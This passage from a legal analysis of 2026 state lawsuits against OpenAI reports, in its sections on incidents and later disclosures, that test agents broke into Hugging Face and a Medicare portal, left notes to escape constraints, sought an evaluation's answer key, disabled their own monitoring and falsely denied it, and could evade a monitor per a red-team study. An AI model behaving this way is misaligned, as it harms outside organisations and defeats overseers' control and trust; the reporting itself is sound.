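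The report about overworked employees is less dramatic but may be more useful, because it offers an ordinary explanation for how OpenAI could overlook a days-long attack. The states could check that explanation against staffing records and monitoring logs. Reuters attributed the report to four people familiar with OpenAI's practices. Their accounts are a good reason to investigate, but the states would need testimony or documents to prove them in court.

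The missed signs of escape that California alleged in November would be a more direct warning. California says they appeared in the weeks before the attack, when agents were already misusing other companies' resources. If it proves this, the July breach was a repeated failure, and OpenAI could not easily call it an unforeseeable accident.

### The August letter and OpenAI's response

Of the eight states that sued in October, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska signed the August letter, and Arizona and West Virginia did not. Florida and Texas, which have brought their own suits, were also among the 15 signatories. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Alaska in place of Arkansas, but the signer was Arkansas's Tim Griffin.

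The attorneys general made three demands:

1. OpenAI must preserve 11 categories of documents and data.
2. It must make sure that no employee suffers for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activity.
3. It must stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it can show that it can run them in a controlled and responsible way.

Besides the Hugging Face breach, the first demand covers any earlier case in which an OpenAI model entered a computer system without permission, and any notes that agents left for later versions. It also covers OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing. If an employee asked in writing for closer monitoring before July, that request could be valuable evidence for the states' wider claim that OpenAI neglected safety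 testing.

In their letter, the attorneys general warned of possible breaches of state and federal privacy and consumer protection rules, but they did not name a statute or explain how OpenAI had broken one. They also did not identify any resident whose data the agents had obtained, which they would probably need to do for a privacy claim.

A letter like this cannot force a company to stop testing or hand over its records, but it puts the company on notice that a lawsuit is likely, so a court may later penalise it for destroying evidence. Alabama, one of the signatories, went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena over what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The multistate subpoena of 12 June predates the breach, so it could not have covered it.

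OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment when the letter became public, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Altman said separately that people's concerns about AI were understandable after the incident. By October, OpenAI said it was reviewing its "misaligned models", meaning models that behave in ways their developer did not intend.

Bird described the breach in two ways that are hard to reconcile. She said OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company, but also that the AI had "weaponized itself". The first account is better for the states because it attributes the breach to decisions made by people at OpenAI. The second makes the agent sound like an independent wrongdoer, though a court can hold only OpenAI responsible. California avoids this problem by dismissing talk of rogue AI as "science fiction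 fantasies" and arguing that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

### OpenAI's other incidents

OpenAI's agents also misbehaved on occasions other than the July breach. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The eight states had filed their complaints two days earlier, so the newest cases may have come too late to include.

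In one incident in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". This is probably at least part of what the states mean when they say agents hacked government systems.

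The Medicare breach may be more useful to the states than its minor effects suggest. It happened before the Hugging Face attack, so if OpenAI knew about it in July, the company had a recent example of an agent entering an outside system. If OpenAI found out later, the breach is further evidence of weak monitoring. The states need to establish when OpenAI discovered it.

In its statement on the October suits, OpenAI said its review had found nothing close to the July incident. That could be true even with 19 published cases, since most of them may have involved a brief or minor departure from instructions. But OpenAI did not define "close". The Medicare breach resembled the July attack in that an agent entered an outside organisation's system, but the two differed in length and in the number of agents involved.

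OpenAI's statement also depends on how well the company can detect its agents' misconduct. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to discover the largest known incident, so its failure to find another is only moderately reassuring. The review was still under way when OpenAI made the statement.

OpenAI was not the only developer to have these problems. According to the headline of a related Fox Business report, Anthropic, a rival developer, said its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during testing. This makes it harder to portray OpenAI as uniquely careless, but it also suggests that developers should have known such tests could affect outsiders, at least once Anthropic's incidents became known.

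### What emerged after the suits

Several important facts became public only after 14 October, so the states could not have relied on them when they filed the eight complaints. However, plaintiffs can often amend a complaint to add new facts.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish a task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The cases resemble those in the earlier reports of disconnected monitors, but this account came from OpenAI itself rather than unnamed sources.

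Two days later METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used, as of 21 July, to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and that when their work began OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR did not investigate the cause of the Hugging Face breach, but its findings are independent evidence that OpenAI could miss misconduct by its own agents.

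OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). This makes another undetected attack less likely, but also suggests that closer monitoring was feasible. The states would still have to show that OpenAI could reasonably have introduced it before July.

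California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, OpenAI's published cases may be a poor guide to the number and severity of incidents.

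### How well the three alleged acts match the record

The evidence for the three acts in the Associated Press report is uneven.

| Alleged act | Closest known incident | Where the account comes from | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked into other companies | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Very well |
| Lied to human users | An agent's false denial that it had weakened monitoring | OpenAI, on 20 October | Partly, and OpenAI disclosed it after the suits |
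| Wrote themselves new mission instructions | Notes apparently left for future versions of an agent | Reuters | Partly, since the reported notes concerned escaping constraints |

Hugging Face has records from the systems the agents entered, and OpenAI accepts that its models were responsible. To prove the hacking, the states therefore do not need to rely on an agent's own description of what it did.

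The claim about lying is less clear. The four attorneys general said OpenAI had admitted that agents arranged ways to lie, so they were presumably relying on something the company disclosed before 14 October. The August letter does not mention a lie to a user. The closest thing in it is the attempt to cheat on the evaluation, which would have misled OpenAI's testers about what the models could do. The false denial that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October is a better match, but in a consumer case it matters whether the agent was addressing an employee or a customer.

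The charge about mission instructions suggests that an agent gave itself a new goal. The notes described in the August letter would instead have helped later agents get around restrictions, whatever their goal. Both would be serious failures of control, but the second does not require a new goal. An agent can break rules to achieve the goal OpenAI gave it, as the agents appear to have done when they searched for the answer key.

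### Three situations the phrase can blur

"Cyberhacking agents" could refer to a model that escapes from a test, a product that exceeds a customer's instructions, or a tool a criminal uses to attack someone. OpenAI's role differs in each case.

| Situation | Who sets the task | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimental model in an internal test | OpenAI | The agent acts outside the test | The Hugging Face breach |
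| A released product working for a customer | The customer | The agent does something the customer did not authorise | An agent breaks into a supplier's website when asked to compare prices (invented) |
| A criminal using a released product | The criminal | The product helps with the attack | Hacking groups that used OpenAI's models for research and coding help |

The last example is from February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft said they had shut down accounts linked to five hacking groups with ties to foreign governments. Calling the models rogue would be misleading, because they did roughly what the users asked and the harmful intention was the users'. The main question for OpenAI was whether it should have detected and blocked those users.

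The same intrusion could fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the agent was told to do. For example, an agent might find a password online and use it to enter a company's private database. This would be a failed test if OpenAI had told the agent to attack only a simulated company, a faulty product if a customer had asked for public information about the company, and misuse if the customer had asked for the private database. The database owner suffers the same harm in each case, but the court would need different records to decide what OpenAI did wrong.

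Some official statements mix up the first two situations. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. The model got out of a test environment, but OpenAI had not offered it to the public. In the August letter, the attorneys general also call the agents OpenAI's "products". Readers could easily conclude that an agent available to ordinary ChatGPT users attacked Hugging Face on its own.

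The distinction is imperfect because the letter describes only one of the two models in the test as unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, may therefore have been available to customers, though with the filters that OpenAI removed for the test. The breach is good evidence of what the model could do without those filters, but much weaker evidence of what it would do for a customer, because the filters might have prevented the attack.

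The difference became more important on 1 October, when OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT. Consumers could now give tasks to these agents, so they had a direct interest in whether the agents would stay within their instructions. The July breach gives consumers a reason to ask, but the states would need evidence about Dots or another released product to show that customers face the same danger.

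Each situation also needs different precautions. Stronger isolation and closer monitoring would help prevent another escape from a test. A customer's agent needs reliable limits on what it can do without permission, while criminal misuse calls for filters and checks on suspicious accounts. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests before July, the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened. Stopping them now would do little to stop criminals who already have access to its products, and could leave OpenAI knowing less about which safeguards its next model needs.

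## Whether an AI agent's hacking can be a consumer protection violation

Hacking wrongs whoever owns the computer, while consumer protection law looks after people who buy and use products. The known victims of OpenAI's agents were other organisations, not ChatGPT's customers. To bring the attacks into a deception claim, the states have to use them as evidence that OpenAI told its customers something false. That argument has five premises:

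1. OpenAI told consumers that it develops AI safely.
2. A reasonable consumer would take that to cover agents OpenAI has not released.
3. The incidents show that it was false.
4. The point was material to people choosing ChatGPT.
5. OpenAI's conduct was part of trade with the state's residents.

A state needs all five, but it does not have to show that a customer was hacked. A deception claim requires no injury, so the people OpenAI misled can be different from the organisations its agents hacked.

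### What OpenAI promised, and about which models

The California Attorney General describes the promise most specifically. California says OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products. OpenAI allegedly said these included robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage.

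OpenAI can reply that "appropriate" is an opinion, but a court can check the claims about monitoring and isolation against records. As with the other testing claims, California and the eight states will have a harder time showing that these assurances reached ordinary customers.

Another difficulty is that a customer who hears that ChatGPT is safe will think of ChatGPT and not of unreleased agents, just as someone who hears that a car is safe will not think of the manufacturer's prototypes. So the claim that ChatGPT "puts safety first", which Nebraska and West Virginia attribute to OpenAI, is a poor basis for a case about agents OpenAI has not released.

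By contrast, consumers don't have to infer that a statement about development covers unreleased models. A company that says it tests its models in secure environments must be talking about the models it is testing, and many of those are not yet on sale. The states can therefore establish this premise fairly easily from what OpenAI said about testing, but will struggle to do so from what it said about its chatbot.

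OpenAI can add that, by California's own account, its public models have safeguards that it left out of the experiments.

### Whether the incidents prove it false

OpenAI can argue that the hacking does not prove it lied about its security, because its agents exploited a software flaw in a test environment it reasonably believed was secure.

The states' best reply is that the July attack was one of many failures. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The significance of that number depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control, which may have included minor incidents.

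The failure rate matters less if OpenAI promised constant oversight, as California alleges. An attack that continues for days without the company noticing contradicts that promise, however many other tests went well. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a report from the AI-assisted news site Headwaters Wire, says California also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If this allegation is true, any claim to monitor continuously was false before an agent escaped.

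The parties could still dispute what oversight means. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI might call automated monitoring constant oversight. But a customer might reasonably imagine employees watching the test, and if none were, that would be enough for the states' claim.

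California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew of the problem, but if it missed them, it may only have been careless. This difference could affect several of the eight states. Idaho can win in either case, because its statute covers companies that should have known the truth. Arkansas requires actual knowledge for a false claim about a product's characteristics, so evidence that OpenAI missed the signs would not be enough there.

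### Whether customers would care

Someone choosing a chatbot is likely to compare the quality of its answers, its price and perhaps its privacy settings. An attack on Hugging Face does not make any of these worse. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, but OpenAI can argue that the presumption is about the safety of the product's users.

Consumers sometimes care about what a product does to other people. In 2016 the FTC sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean diesel" cars that it had designed to cheat emissions tests. The extra pollution harmed anyone who breathed it, but the people deceived were Volkswagen's customers, and the FTC did not have to show that the pollution had made any of them ill.

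The comparison only partly helps the states, because Volkswagen advertised low emissions to sell its cars. The states need evidence that OpenAI advertised careful testing to sell ChatGPT, or that customers would have behaved differently had they known the truth. Researchers could survey two groups of adults, showing both the same advertisement but telling only one about the escapes, and compare how many people in each would subscribe. OpenAI's own records could also provide evidence, since a wave of cancellations after July would strengthen the states' case and steady growth would weaken it.

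California also alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If those systems held customers' conversations or payment details, the tests endangered ChatGPT users, and that danger would be material in the ordinary sense. A state would have to find out what the agents could reach.

### Whether it was trade

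OpenAI was not selling anything when it ran the July test, so a claim that treats the hack itself as the deceptive practice would probably fail. The states should instead argue that the deceptive practice was promoting ChatGPT to residents with false assurances, and use the hack as evidence that the assurances were false.

The statutes also differ in how they define trade. Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia include commerce that affects the state's people directly or indirectly. Arizona and Iowa require a connection with the sale or advertisement of merchandise, a term that includes services, and Kansas requires a connection with a consumer transaction. The narrower wording should be only a small obstacle when the deception is in an advertisement, but a much greater one for a claim that challenges the test directly.

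### Three people a state might put forward

If a subscriber in Idaho who only asks ChatGPT for recipes saw OpenAI's assurances about testing, the state can treat her as someone they were likely to mislead, even though she lost nothing. But she may not care how OpenAI tests agents she will never use, so the argument that the assurances were material is weak in her case. A judge could fine OpenAI for misleading people like her, but would have trouble deciding what it should repay, since she received the recipes she paid for. She would have a better claim if experimental agents had gained access to her chats.

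Suppose a small firm gives an OpenAI agent its passwords and asks it to process invoices. The firm has reason to care whether OpenAI can keep track of its agents, so OpenAI's disclosure that one of them weakened safety monitoring and then denied doing so is directly relevant to the purchase. This is the strongest of the three cases for deception, although OpenAI can point to the filters on its released agents and to any warnings in the firm's contract.

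The firm's legal form could matter too. The Kansas statute treats individuals, sole proprietors and family partnerships as consumers, even when they buy something for a business or farm, but it does not cover ordinary corporations. A Kansas farmer who runs an agent in his own name could therefore qualify when a corporation using the same agent would not.

The third person has never used ChatGPT, but an organisation that the agents attacked holds her personal records. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that researchers found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. Suppose she is a former student of that university who now lives in Iowa, and the agents copied her records. OpenAI did not deceive her, because she never relied on anything it said and was not deciding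 whether to use its product. She could have suffered more than the subscriber or the firm, but her case matters to the deception argument only as evidence that the assurances were false.

### Pleading the tests as an unfair practice

If a state pleads the testing itself as an unfair practice, it has to meet the unfairness test, which starts from the injury. It does not have to prove what OpenAI promised, what consumers understood or whether they cared. Under this test, the former student is the best example, and the recipe subscriber, who was not injured, is almost irrelevant.

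Courts have applied this test to harm suffered by people who had no dealings with the company. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court considered a website that let users create and send cheques without properly verifying that they owned the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw cheques on strangers' accounts. The court held the company responsible for an unfair practice, even though the victims had never used the site and the fraudsters had chosen them. OpenAI's connection to the harm is closer in one respect, because OpenAI set the task and ran the agents itself, with no outside criminal involved.

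The victims in *Neovi* lost money, or spent time getting it back. The eight states need residents with comparable injuries, and the August letter named none. Hugging Face was clearly harmed, but its status as a consumer is doubtful because it was not buying anything from OpenAI. Stolen personal data might be enough, particularly if it included health records, but courts have not settled whether exposure is a substantial injury when no one has misused the data.

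Iowa faces a particular problem because its definition requires a practice to cause injury, while the federal test also covers practices "likely to cause" it. If Iowa brings its separate claim about agent testing under that definition, a dangerous test that hurt no consumer would not be enough. The state would also have to connect the test to the sale or advertisement of a product. It could argue that OpenAI tests models in order to sell them, but that reasoning would cover almost everything a manufacturer does in its laboratory.

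Idaho faces a similar obstacle. Its statute forbids unconscionable practices, and the factors it gives courts for identifying them mainly concern how a company treats buyers, such as whether it takes advantage of someone who cannot protect their own interests. An experiment on a model's hacking ability doesn't much resemble mistreatment of a buyer.

The rest of the unfairness test favours the states. People cannot avoid an attack on a university's database by choosing their chatbot carefully. Testing a model's hacking ability has benefits, because developers need to know what it can do before they release it. But the states can accept those benefits and object only to the tests' poor isolation and monitoring, which are much cheaper to fix.

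Sam Altman's argument for tolerating "some bad things" is also weaker for an AI agent's hacking than for ChatGPT. In the remark that Opsahl quotes, Altman cited the benefits of the technology and "people having the agency". The point about agency doesn't apply to the people whose data was on a hacked server because, unlike adults who use a chatbot despite its risks, they did not choose to take the risk.

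OpenAI's response to the incidents might help show that it could have been more careful. Headwaters Wire reports that the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, by California's account. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later precautions to prove earlier fault, but they may allow the evidence for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim that the precaution was not feasible.

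### Idaho's threat of civilizational collapse

In a sentence that Fortune quotes, Idaho writes that the public "has suffered irreparable harm" and gives as examples lost loved ones, cyberattacks and now "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". It blames OpenAI's reckless behaviour and ChatGPT's "uniquely dangerous features and content".

The threat adds little to a deception claim, because Idaho cannot use a forecast of what AI might do to prove that OpenAI described ChatGPT falsely. At most, the forecast could help Idaho prove materiality, since anyone would want to know that a product carried such a risk. Idaho would still have to identify a statement that concealed the risk, perhaps one about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risks.

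The threat of collapse is hard to treat as an injury under the unfairness test. The FTC's 1980 policy covers a significant risk of concrete harm but excludes speculative harm. The July attack is concrete, but to put collapse in the same category, Idaho would need expert evidence of how one of OpenAI's models could cause it and how likely that is. Idaho would also have to explain how the threat relates to ChatGPT's features, because the known attacks on other organisations came mainly from experiments.

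The phrase could be more useful in supporting an injunction. "Irreparable harm" means harm that money cannot put right later, and courts usually look for it before they grant an emergency order. The Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues, including Idaho's, used similar language in August when they warned of an "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". A danger to civilization would be a strong reason to grant the limits Idaho wants on deploying and testing advanced models.

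The collapse of civilization would be irreparable, but showing that it is "plausible" may not justify a preliminary injunction. In *Winter* (2008), the US Supreme Court said that a plaintiff seeking one must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. That decision governs federal courts, and an Idaho judge may be less demanding when a statute authorises the state to ask for an injunction. Even so, "plausible" is a low standard for an order that could stop a company's most important research. The record of escapes is a better basis for an order about secure testing, and it doesn't require the judge to predict whether civilization will collapse.

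California's complaint could give Idaho some support. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the danger as something politicians invented. But the employees' warning is a prediction, and it attributes the danger to rapid progress in AI generally rather than to the chatbot Idaho blames.

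Idaho would probably keep all of its legal claims even if a judge ignored the phrase. The phrase makes the case sound more urgent, but it could also let OpenAI portray the better-supported allegations as exaggerated.

### California's suit and public nuisance

California's lawsuit of 16 November focuses on the agents. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta drew on two of these categories when he announced the suit, saying that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight and misled the public about it.

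California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which many consumer statutes do not. If a practice breaks another law, the state does not always have to show that it was also deceptive or unfair. That other law could be a computer crime statute, but such statutes usually require someone to have entered a system knowingly, which would raise the question of whether anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

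California also claims public nuisance, which protects rights the public shares and does not require a misled customer, a sale or an injury to a consumer. The claim suits the state's complaint that OpenAI's experiments imposed costs on outsiders. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from those experiments.

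The main objection to the nuisance claim is that an attack on Hugging Face violated that company's rights, not the public's. California's nuisance law requires an effect on a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The state answers that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that uses a computer or an internet connection, but a court may want evidence that the agents have already interfered with something the public shares. The reported attacks on government databases and public information sites would be stronger evidence of that than the attack on Hugging Face.

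Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it. California can distinguish the Oklahoma case because OpenAI had not sold the experimental agents and was running them itself. Florida's nuisance claim is harder to make because it concerns ChatGPT, and much of the alleged harm depends on what users did with it.

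A court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to abate it, which means removing the danger. OpenAI will say it has already done this by monitoring many more of its tests. California would need to show that the danger continues, and the information about other incidents that it says OpenAI is withholding could be crucial.

Headwaters Wire reports that California wants OpenAI to give up gains from the alleged violations and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each one. There are two named defendants, so the penalty would be $5,000 per violation. The total again depends on what the court counts:

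| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action in the Hugging Face attack, by California's count | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each misled Californian | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

If the court counted only losses of control as violations, the penalty would be trivial for OpenAI, and the orders about testing would matter far more than the money. California could get a very large penalty by counting misled residents instead, but it would then have to prove the same things about OpenAI's statements and customers that the eight states must prove.

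California may have another advantage over them. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. This account comes from *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. If OpenAI broke the agreement, California might be able to enforce it regardless of what consumers believed.

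### Oregon's suit

Oregon sued on 17 November, a day after California, but its case resembles the October claims about children. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a $2.035 billion suit accusing OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety. Neither its headline nor its summary mentions agents.

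| | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Main conduct | Testing experimental agents without adequate safeguards | Offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm and emotional dependence |
| People allegedly misled | Customers and the public | Parents and the public |
| People allegedly harmed or endangered | Hacked organisations and anyone who relies on connected computers | Children who use ChatGPT |
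| Role of the "over 80" admission | Evidence that the attack was part of a pattern | None in the summary of the suit |

Oregon can establish each premise more easily. A statement that ChatGPT is safe for children describes the product children use, and parents have an obvious reason to care about it. Oregon can test the claim against actual conversations, and offering the chatbot to families is clearly trade. The people who relied on the assurance are in the same households as those who suffered.

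Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, also accuses OpenAI of misleading "the public about the safety of their products", which is broad enough to include adults. But he links that accusation to a claim that OpenAI put profits ahead of children's safety, not to the company's experiments. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages to compensate Oregonians. Neither demand depends on proving that an agent left its test environment.

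## Defences that could defeat the claims as a whole

By early December 2026, seven weeks after the eight states sued, there were no reports that OpenAI had answered a complaint, asked a court to dismiss a case, or tried to move one to federal court, or that any court had ruled. The cases are in eight county courts, so some filings may have gone unnoticed.

So far OpenAI has responded mainly through the press. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Levy that the company wants to work with states on "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry". The rest of its statement is largely about teenagers, and the two figures it gives don't rebut claims about adults. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that on average they spend under 15 minutes a day on it.

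The call for industry-wide rules is a policy argument, not a legal defence. A judge deciding whether OpenAI misled Iowans will not excuse it because its rivals did the same. The argument could matter more in settlement talks, since OpenAI would not want to accept limits that don't apply to its competitors. Meta had the same concern after its August settlement and, as Levy notes, quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

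### What OpenAI has tried in other cases

Florida's suit is the best guide to what OpenAI might do next. OpenAI moved that case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one of its ten counts depends on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting data from children under 13. Florida called the move "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida had cited COPPA only as part of a state consumer claim, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

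In September the federal court ruled against OpenAI and sent the case back to state court because it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). The move to federal court and back took about ten weeks. Florida later requested a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). By early December there was no report of a ruling on that request.

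OpenAI could also try to move the Arkansas and Montana cases to federal court, since Stanciuc says those states also accuse it of collecting children's data unlawfully. A defendant normally has 30 days from receiving a complaint to do this. OpenAI moved Florida's case 31 days after the state filed it, and for the October cases, 31 days after filing was 14 November. The deadline has therefore probably passed, unless a state was slow to deliver its complaint or later adds a federal issue.

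A California state court is handling many of the private lawsuits together, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. In March 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide so that the California proceeding could go first (Mealey's, 2026, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*). OpenAI cannot move the eight state suits into that proceeding, because a California judge has no power over an enforcement action in Idaho. An early ruling in California could still influence judges elsewhere.

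The table lists the known uses of each defence. OpenAI could raise any of these defences in the eight October cases, but it is not known to have done so yet.

| Defence | Known use |
|---|---|
| The case belongs in federal court | Raised by OpenAI against Florida, and rejected |
| Section 230 | Raised by OpenAI against the parents of Adam Raine in November 2025, according to press reports of its filing |
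| First Amendment | Raised by Character Technologies in a private suit |
| Federal preemption | Rejected in Florida's case as a ground for federal jurisdiction, but still available as a defence in state court |
| Warnings and terms of use | Raised by OpenAI against the Raines and in a defamation case that it won |
| No duty to warn | Raised by OpenAI in a private suit over the Florida State University shooting |

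In the Florida State case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Those arguments answer a negligence claim, but they are much less useful against a deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told consumers rather than what it owed the victims of a crime. Stanciuc, citing Reuters, says the eight states' October suits also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. The arguments could matter to that claim, since OpenAI can say that it did not cause harm it could not foresee.

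OpenAI might also argue that a court in, for example, Mason County, West Virginia, has no authority over a company based in San Francisco. TikTok made this argument in Kentucky and lost, because it had hundreds of thousands of users there and sold advertising aimed at them. The argument is similarly weak for OpenAI because it has many users in each state.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people provide. Congress wrote it with message boards in mind. To use it, a company must show that:

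1. it provides an interactive computer service
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information
3. somebody else provided that information.

A company that is even partly responsible for creating the information cannot meet the third condition.

OpenAI's best argument that Section 230 covers ChatGPT's output is that the model draws on text other people wrote and responds to a prompt the user supplied. The argument is most convincing when ChatGPT quotes a web page and least convincing when it composes something new, such as its assurances to Allan Brooks that he was not deluded. No other person wrote those sentences, and OpenAI trained the model that did. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, but their later opinions do not bind judges interpreting the statute.

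The states can avoid most of the dispute over Section 230 by suing over OpenAI's own statements. Suppose ChatGPT invents a tax deduction and a user claims it. If the user sues over the answer, the court has to decide who provided it. If a state instead sues over an advertisement that promised reliable tax help, the information that broke the law is the advertisement, which OpenAI wrote. The invented deduction is only evidence that the advertisement was false, so the state's claim could survive even if Section 230 protected the answer.

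| What the state blames | Who provided the information | Strength of a Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's advertisement or blog post | OpenAI | Very weak |
| An answer that ChatGPT composed | Disputed | Weak to moderate |
| A web page that ChatGPT quoted | The page's author | Strongest |
| An agent's break-in during a test | Nobody, since the claim concerns an intrusion | Very weak |

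The states appear to have planned for this. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the suits' core allegation is that OpenAI publicly marketed ChatGPT as safe while accelerating safety testing.

Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, show where the states' approach could fail. In 2024 the court allowed claims that the maker of Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, had broken its promise to unmask and ban users who sent harassing messages, but held that Section 230 barred claims that the app's design was dangerous. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), it rejected a misrepresentation claim based on the dating app's statement that it aimed to provide a "safe and secure environment", because it read the statement as a general description of how Grindr moderated its users rather than a specific promise.

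*Grindr* is OpenAI's best precedent against the claims about "safety first", which also face the puffery objection. But the danger on Grindr came from other users, so calling the app safe was partly a statement about policing them. When OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe, it describes how its own model behaves. The states would further reduce the risk to these claims by relying on specific statements, such as those about tests and safeguards, rather than general ones.

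State judges have mostly allowed comparable cases against social media companies to continue. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Kentucky's Scott Circuit Court refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok. The judge held that Section 230 did not bar the claims at that stage because Kentucky based them on TikTok's design choices and its statements about safety and screen-time tools, and expressly not on the content of users' videos. She cited similar decisions from Vermont, Tennessee, Arkansas, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia, and found a November 2025 ruling by the Nevada Supreme Court persuasive. A California judge tentatively reached the same conclusion about TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

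These rulings do not bind the eight judges, though the Arkansas decision comes from one of the eight states. They are also preliminary. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the state's allegations are true, so a company can raise Section 230 again after the parties have gathered evidence. The states should still find Section 230 easier to overcome against OpenAI than Kentucky does against TikTok, because TikTok could point to videos its users had made.

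### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish or restrict speech. It could protect ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's public statements, or both, and the argument differs for each.

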